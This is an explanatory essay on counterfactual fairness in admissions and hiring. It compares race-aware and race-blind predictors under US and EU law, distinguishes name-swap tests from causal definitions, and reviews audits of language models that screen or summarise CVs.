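In their example, a city can give one person a subsidy to move to a better-connected neighbourhood. It would raise a minority resident's income over ten years by $100,000 and a majority resident's by $150,000, because discrimination limits what the first can gain from moving. A city that maximises total income would choose the majority resident. (Kusner and colleagues say that this depends on the two people's qualifications, but in their equation the qualifications add the same amount to the total whoever gets the subsidy.)

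Their method limits how much anyone may gain from belonging to a particular group. Let zᵢ be 1 if person i gets the benefit, and let **z** be the list of all these choices. The city maximises total expected outcomes within its budget, subject to

E[Yᵢ(aᵢ, **z**)] − E[Yᵢ(a′, **z**)] < τ

for every person i and every other group a′, given what it knows about the person. The left-hand side is the person's "counterfactual privilege". With the subsidy, the majority resident would earn $50,000 more than he would have earned with it as a member of the minority. If τ is $40,000, the city can't choose him and gives the subsidy to the minority resident, so the total gain falls from $150,000 to $100,000.

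Kusner and colleagues applied this to funding for advanced classes in New York City schools, aiming to get more pupils to take college-entrance exams. A class at one school can also benefit nearby schools, so the model in *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) lets each school's result depend on its own funding and that of its five nearest schools. A school's privilege is how much more it benefits than it would have with a different racial mix.

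A law school could use the same approach to allocate scholarships or tutoring. Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend something similar, because they also want schools to choose policies by their consequences. But they would weigh diversity against other goals, while Kusner and colleagues set a fixed limit on privilege. Either way, the school needs to know how its decisions affect people, which past students' grades alone don't show.

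### The fairer predictor is the one that uses race

Fair Add needs an applicant's race to subtract her group's average scores, while Unaware doesn't use race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain that American disparate-treatment law restricts policies that refer explicitly to race or sex but generally allows those that don't, unless they use an obvious proxy.

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), a case about gay and transgender employees, the Supreme Court applied a "but-for" test to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in employment. Mossé and colleagues quote the Court's instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". They treat this as the same causal idea of discrimination used in algorithmic definitions such as counterfactual fairness. But the test's result depends on what counts as one thing. The table shows what happens to the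 prediction for the black woman in the invented example, who has a GPA of 3.3 and an LSAT score of 34.

| Change | Fair Add | Same weights on raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Only the race in her file becomes white | falls by 0.47 | no change |
| She is white from the start, and her scores change too | no change | rises by 0.47 |

The first row resembles the Carson test, and the second is Definition 5. The court's wording in *Bostock* seems to fit the first row better, which would make race a but-for cause of Fair Add's prediction. This is an inference, because the case didn't involve test scores that a protected attribute had already affected.

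University admissions fall under the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI of the same Act, not Title VII. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that used race as one factor among many. Colleges may still consider "an applicant's discussion of how race affected the applicant's life". Fair Add doesn't use such evidence. In the invented example, it gives every black applicant the same 7-point LSAT credit, regardless of how race affected her life. A court would therefore probably reject it, although the 2023 case concerned admissions officers' use of race, not a statistical correction. The group cutoffs that beat the lottery in the example above would face the same difficulty.

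A school can't easily make its admissions counterfactually fair by leaving race out of its predictor. If race affects every recorded feature, the theorem of Fawkes and Evans implies that a counterfactually fair predictor will almost always give everyone the same prediction.

#### What legal scholars propose

*Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, a law article about when a state may use an algorithm that takes sex as an input, proposes that courts ask why sex predicts the trait of interest. If the likely reason is past injustice, they should presume that using sex is illegal. Applied to race, this principle would count against the Full predictor, which lowers predictions for groups that have earned lower grades. It is less clear how the principle applies to Fair Add, which also uses a correlation between race and scores that may come from injustice, but does so to remove the effect of that injustice.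 A literal reading of the rule may not favour Fair Add, but the purpose expressed in the article's name for it, "Anti-Compounding Injustice", does.

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) says that an algorithm designed to favour a disadvantaged group would probably be illegal in the United States after the recent rulings, but could be easier to justify in the European Union. American disparate treatment law requires intent to discriminate, whereas EU direct discrimination law depends on the grounds for a decision, so an EU court could find direct discrimination in an algorithm that nobody meant to be biased. Whether an EU university could use Fair Add would still depend on whether a court saw the correction as favouring a group or as measuring its members more accurately.

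### Disparate impact in late 2026

A second branch of American law, disparate impact, seems more promising for a predictor like Fair Add because it concerns results and doesn't require proof of intent. In a 1971 case, the Supreme Court ruled against the Duke Power Company for requiring a high school diploma for promotion, because the rule excluded many black employees and had little to do with job performance.

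Courts have used a three-step test in employment cases. The employee shows that a practice causes a disparity, and the employer then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business purpose. The employee can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025), the alternative must serve the same purpose, and the employer must be able to find it without undue hardship.

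Suppose a law firm hired graduates using a formula like Unaware. An applicant could point to Fair Add as an alternative, since its error in the 2017 study was less than 3% higher. But the firm would have to use race to adopt Fair Add, and could then face a claim of disparate treatment. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that because many different models can be about equally accurate, businesses should have a duty to search among them for one with less disparate impact. The search could find a model that reduces the disparity without taking race as an input, but if race affects all the model's inputs, it would almost never be counterfactually fair.

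Federal support for disparate impact shrank rapidly in 2026. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the government's guidelines on disparate impact in employment unconstitutional. According to Knappenberger's *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (2026), the office believes the law bans only practices that suggest "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". The office also said that selection procedures such as SAT scores are presumptively job-related. Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department rescinded its own regulation that month. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases.

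*Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (Ma, 2026) reports the change that matters most to a law school. On 23 July, the department announced that it would remove disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations and no longer treat a school policy as discriminatory unless it was intended to discriminate. A law school that uses Unaware is therefore unlikely to face action from the department over disparate impact. But agencies can't repeal statutes, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also note that some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws of their own.

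#### A correction that doesn't mention race

On 19 October, the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The county screens all pupils for academic potential and then holds a lottery among those who qualify. Part of the screening compares a pupil's test scores with those of pupils from families with similar incomes, according to KSL's *US Supreme Court to hear Maryland case involving race in school admissions*. This comparison resembles Fair Add with income in place of race. A group of parents claims that the county uses income as a proxy for race and discriminates against Asian American applicants. Two lower courts rejected the claim, partly because Asian Americans made up a larger share of those admitted than of those who applied.

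The justices will consider whether courts may dismiss a claim of intentional discrimination when the policy hasn't disproportionately harmed the group in question. They should rule by the end of June 2027. If the parents win, it would be riskier for a law school to correct scores for income or schooling in order to admit more black students. If the county wins, such corrections would be safer, but that wouldn't make them counterfactually fair. In the earlier schooling example, giving 5 LSAT points to everyone from an underfunded school would close only 3 points of the 7-point racial gap.

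## Do current tests called "counterfactual fairness" measure the same thing?

They don't. Many current tests are swap tests, which change only a person's recorded group, or a name or word that signals it, and leave the rest of the file as it was. Definition 5 also requires changing whatever the group has affected, such as an applicant's test scores.

The *Fairness* module of Google's machine-learning course teaches the swap version with an example about college admissions. The college knows the demographic group of only 6 of its 100 candidates, too few to compare admission rates. It can still look for two candidates from different groups who are identical in every other respect and check whether they get the same prediction. The course calls this counterfactual fairness, but Kusner and colleagues distinguished this equal-score comparison from their definition.

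Some researchers make the same change while citing the 2017 paper. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) give a formula close to Definition 5 but say it applies "provided all other attributes remain constant". *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating generative models, attributes a similar condition to Kusner and colleagues.

The mistake is easy to make because X = x appears on both sides of the formula, but only as evidence about the person. A swap test instead keeps X fixed at x. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that ignoring the links between features makes counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness.

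The 2017 meaning is still in use too. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) recalculates a person's other features before testing the prediction, then counts how many unfavourable predictions become favourable and how many favourable ones become unfavourable.

### Opposite verdicts on the same predictors

Unaware doesn't use race as an input, so it passes a swap test on any data, but it generally fails Definition 5 if race affects LSAT or GPA. Fair Add passes Definition 5 if its equations are right, but it fails the swap test. In the invented example, swapping the black woman's race lowered her prediction by 0.47.

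A school that relied on a swap test would therefore keep Unaware and reject the predictor designed to remove her disadvantage. Requiring both tests wouldn't help much if race affects every other recorded feature. In that case, by Fawkes and Evans's theorem, almost the only way to pass both is to give everyone the same prediction.

The tests agree when the protected attribute affects none of the other features. A swap test also matches path-specific fairness when the user declares every feature fair. It can be the right test for someone who accepts that assumption, but most people who run a swap test never state the assumption.

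A test's name doesn't reliably indicate its type. *FlipTest* (2019) compares its own method with the 2017 audit on law-school data. Despite its name, the method changes the other inputs as well as the race label, using optimal transport to generate them.

### From people to pieces of text

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, adapted the idea to software that flags abusive comments. One such classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They called a classifier f counterfactually fair if

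|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

for every text x and every altered version x′ in a set Φ(x). The formula leaves open how to produce the altered versions, so it doesn't require an explicit causal model. Garg and colleagues produced them by swapping words from a list of 50 identity terms. They named this narrower requirement counterfactual token fairness and acknowledged that it was "more limited than general counterfactual fairness".

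The limitation matters less for a comment than for a law-school applicant. Editing a word is a well-defined change to a text, and Garg and colleagues point out that it avoids the dispute over whether anyone can intervene on a person's race. But single-word swaps can't turn "Christians go to church" into "Jews go to temple". Some swaps should also change the prediction, because "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on comments that human raters had judged non-toxic, where they expected fewer such cases.

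One of Garg and colleagues' methods, blindness, replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so, like Unaware, it passes the test by construction. They warn that the classifier may still discriminate through other words associated with a group.

Lohia's *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extended the technique by swapping several words at once and adding nationality, disability and religion. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing* (2023) describes a software version of Garg and colleagues' training method, which penalises differences between the outputs for a text and its altered version. It repeats their warning that for many swaps the outputs need not be identical.

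The limitation matters more when the text is a CV, because the applicant's race may also have affected the schooling and jobs it lists.

### What audits of language models found

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a large swap test of this kind, though they don't call it counterfactual fairness. They gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real job postings. The two candidates in a pair had the same education and work history, but one had a name typical of black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. For each candidate, the model answered yes or no to offering a telephone interview.

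GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, from 2023, were yes 2.12 percentage points more often for white-sounding names than for black-sounding ones. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points, and none significantly favoured white-sounding names.

Many individual answers changed in ways these averages don't show. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and the black-sounding name in 443, so its answer changed in 5.8% of pairs. Even the most consistent of the later models changed its answer in 547 pairs, or 2.3%. In any one pair, though, the particular names may have caused the change, rather than the race they suggest.

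Gao and colleagues regard a gap in either direction as unfair. Under Definition 5, a gap in favour of black-sounding names could also offset disadvantages already reflected in the CVs, as Fair Add's use of race does. The study gives no evidence that the models calculated such a correction, but a swap test couldn't be used to distinguish a correction from a bias.

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) do use the term "counterfactual fairness" in *Bias in the Tails*. They had four language models write 982,656 short summaries of synthetic CVs, each matched to a job posting. Every CV appeared under eight names, which signalled four racial or ethnic groups and two sexes. Three sentences of each summary described the candidate's experience, and the fourth assessed their fit for the job. Two language models then scored the candidates out of 10.

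The table shows how often the same CV passed under one of two names and failed under the other, with a pass mark of 6. The Gemma model wrote the summaries.

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV itself | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Only the sentence assessing fit | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

When the judges read only the assessment, average scores barely differed between groups, so an audit of averages would have found little wrong. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the system violates counterfactual fairness because changing only the name changes the score.

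That conclusion needs more evidence even if one accepts the swap. Definition 5 compares distributions, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't violate it. Nghiem and colleagues ran each case twice with the same name to measure this variation. Of the cases where a new name greatly changed the tone of the assessment, 72 to 88% also changed greatly when the name stayed the same. Changing the name had some additional effect in the three open models, but little in GPT-4o-mini. Two runs per name are too few to compare the distributions for a single candidate.

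Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, quote the 2017 formula and adapt it to chatbots by changing only the demographic wording of a request. To address the problem of "That's so gay", they labelled each of about 2,500 pairs of requests by whether race or sex should affect the answer. They trained a small model on the pairs where neither should, using reinforcement learning that rewarded responses a second model scored highly.

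Ordinary training made the answers more helpful but also widened the differences between groups, partly because the scoring model gave identical answers higher scores when the request mentioned a white person or a man. The best of four corrections swapped the demographic words in the answers so that the scoring model could score both sets under the same request. The differences still grew, but more slowly.

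### Letting a language model change the other features

Anderson and colleagues built both kinds of counterfactual for the same data. In one set, they changed only the recorded race. In the other, they also used a language model to propose changes to features that race might have affected. The data came from COMPAS and from a tool that estimates young children's risk of a urinary tract infection. The predictor was TabPFN, the network trained on synthetic causal models.

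They checked the language model's proposals against a causal graph that LiNGAM had inferred from the data, and rejected 32% for the infection data and 23% for COMPAS, leaving 271 and 2,853 pairs respectively. The check is only as reliable as the graph, and LiNGAM assumes linear relationships and no hidden common causes. Every feature in the infection data has only two values, which linear equations describe poorly.

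They used each set of pairs to calculate a direction in the network's internal values that represented the change of race, then shifted those values to reduce its influence. The table shows the resulting changes in accuracy and in the counterfactual gap, which is the average difference between the predicted probabilities for a person's real and counterfactual records.

| Pairs used to find the direction | Infection data: gap | Infection data: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | COMPAS: accuracy |
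|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race swapped, infection data | −0.154 | −0.055 | −0.089 | −0.043 |
| Race swapped, COMPAS | −0.125 | −0.010 | +0.165 | −0.025 |
| Language model, infection data | −0.021 | 0 | −0.018 | −0.020 |
| Language model, COMPAS | −0.088 | 0 | −0.046 | −0.006 |

Simple swaps mostly reduced the gap more than the language model's pairs did, but they also lowered accuracy more, and in one case they widened the gap. Anderson and colleagues suspect the gap grew because the swap left features correlated with race unchanged. They think swaps can create unrealistic records, so the direction partly reflects how unrealistic the records are instead of race.

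These results don't show which kind of counterfactual is closer to the truth. The sets differed in size and filtering, and each method's gap seems to have been measured on its own kind of pair, so a smaller reduction may mean only that the gap was smaller to begin with. The language model was also told to make "minimal" changes. Minimal changes are useful for advising someone how to get a different decision, but Definition 5 needs the full effect of race. If race lowered an applicant's LSAT score by 7 points, a counterfactual that raised it by 2 would hide most of the unfairness.

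Anderson and colleagues also conclude that their method worked mainly on the direct effect of race, not on effects through correlated features. Their calculation can't separate the two, because its mediator is a layer of the network. A "direct" effect in this calculation is one that bypasses the layer, and it could still come from a change in a person's other features.

### Comparing applicants with real people

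Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, reject simple swaps for credit decisions. If a lender changes an applicant's race but keeps her postcode, the resulting combination may hardly exist in a segregated city. They instead match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome. This method requires no causal graph, and they explicitly do not claim that the matches are valid causal counterfactuals.

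Their test compares the reasons for two predictions as well as the predictions themselves. It calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction and scores the difference from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (the opposite pattern). Training a model to reduce this score lowered it from 0.56 to 0.21 on German credit records and from 0.48 to 0.08 on American income records. On mortgage data from 2024, the score was 0.26, compared with 0.36 to 0.40 for other methods.

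A high score doesn't prove that a model uses a different formula for each group. The matching covers only financial features, but the score includes every feature the model uses. In the income data, for example, two matched people can have different levels of education. Education would then contribute differently to their predictions even if the model used the same formula for everyone.

Matching also does little to account for disadvantages that affect the matched features. In the law-school example, it would compare the black woman who scored 34 with a white student who scored about the same and earned similar first-year grades. The comparison would leave out whatever had lowered her score and grades, as a swap test does.

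### What each test can detect

A swap test works well for checking whether a system directly uses a protected attribute or its signals. An auditor only has to submit altered files and compare the outputs. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) explicitly defends this narrower aim. Its method sets protected attributes and their close proxies to the values of the advantaged group, keeps "merit" features such as education fixed, and scores the applicant again. On the American income records, reviewing the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest found 55% of the people whom the protected features had harmed, compared with 6% when choosing cases by group membership.

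"Harmed" means that the swap changed the decision against them, so the figure doesn't include disadvantages reflected in their education or work history. Barach found that correcting the flagged decisions narrowed the gap between the groups' success rates, but a substantial gap remained because the merit features were still correlated with group membership. Some of that gap might be unfair under Definition 5, but deciding how much requires a causal model.

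Using both tests can show whether a protected attribute affects a prediction directly or through other variables. In the invented law-school example, race affects a prediction from raw scores only through the scores. For Fair Add, a direct effect of −0.47 cancels the effect of 0.47 through the scores. An auditor could measure the direct effect by querying the predictor, but the effect through the scores depends on the causal model.
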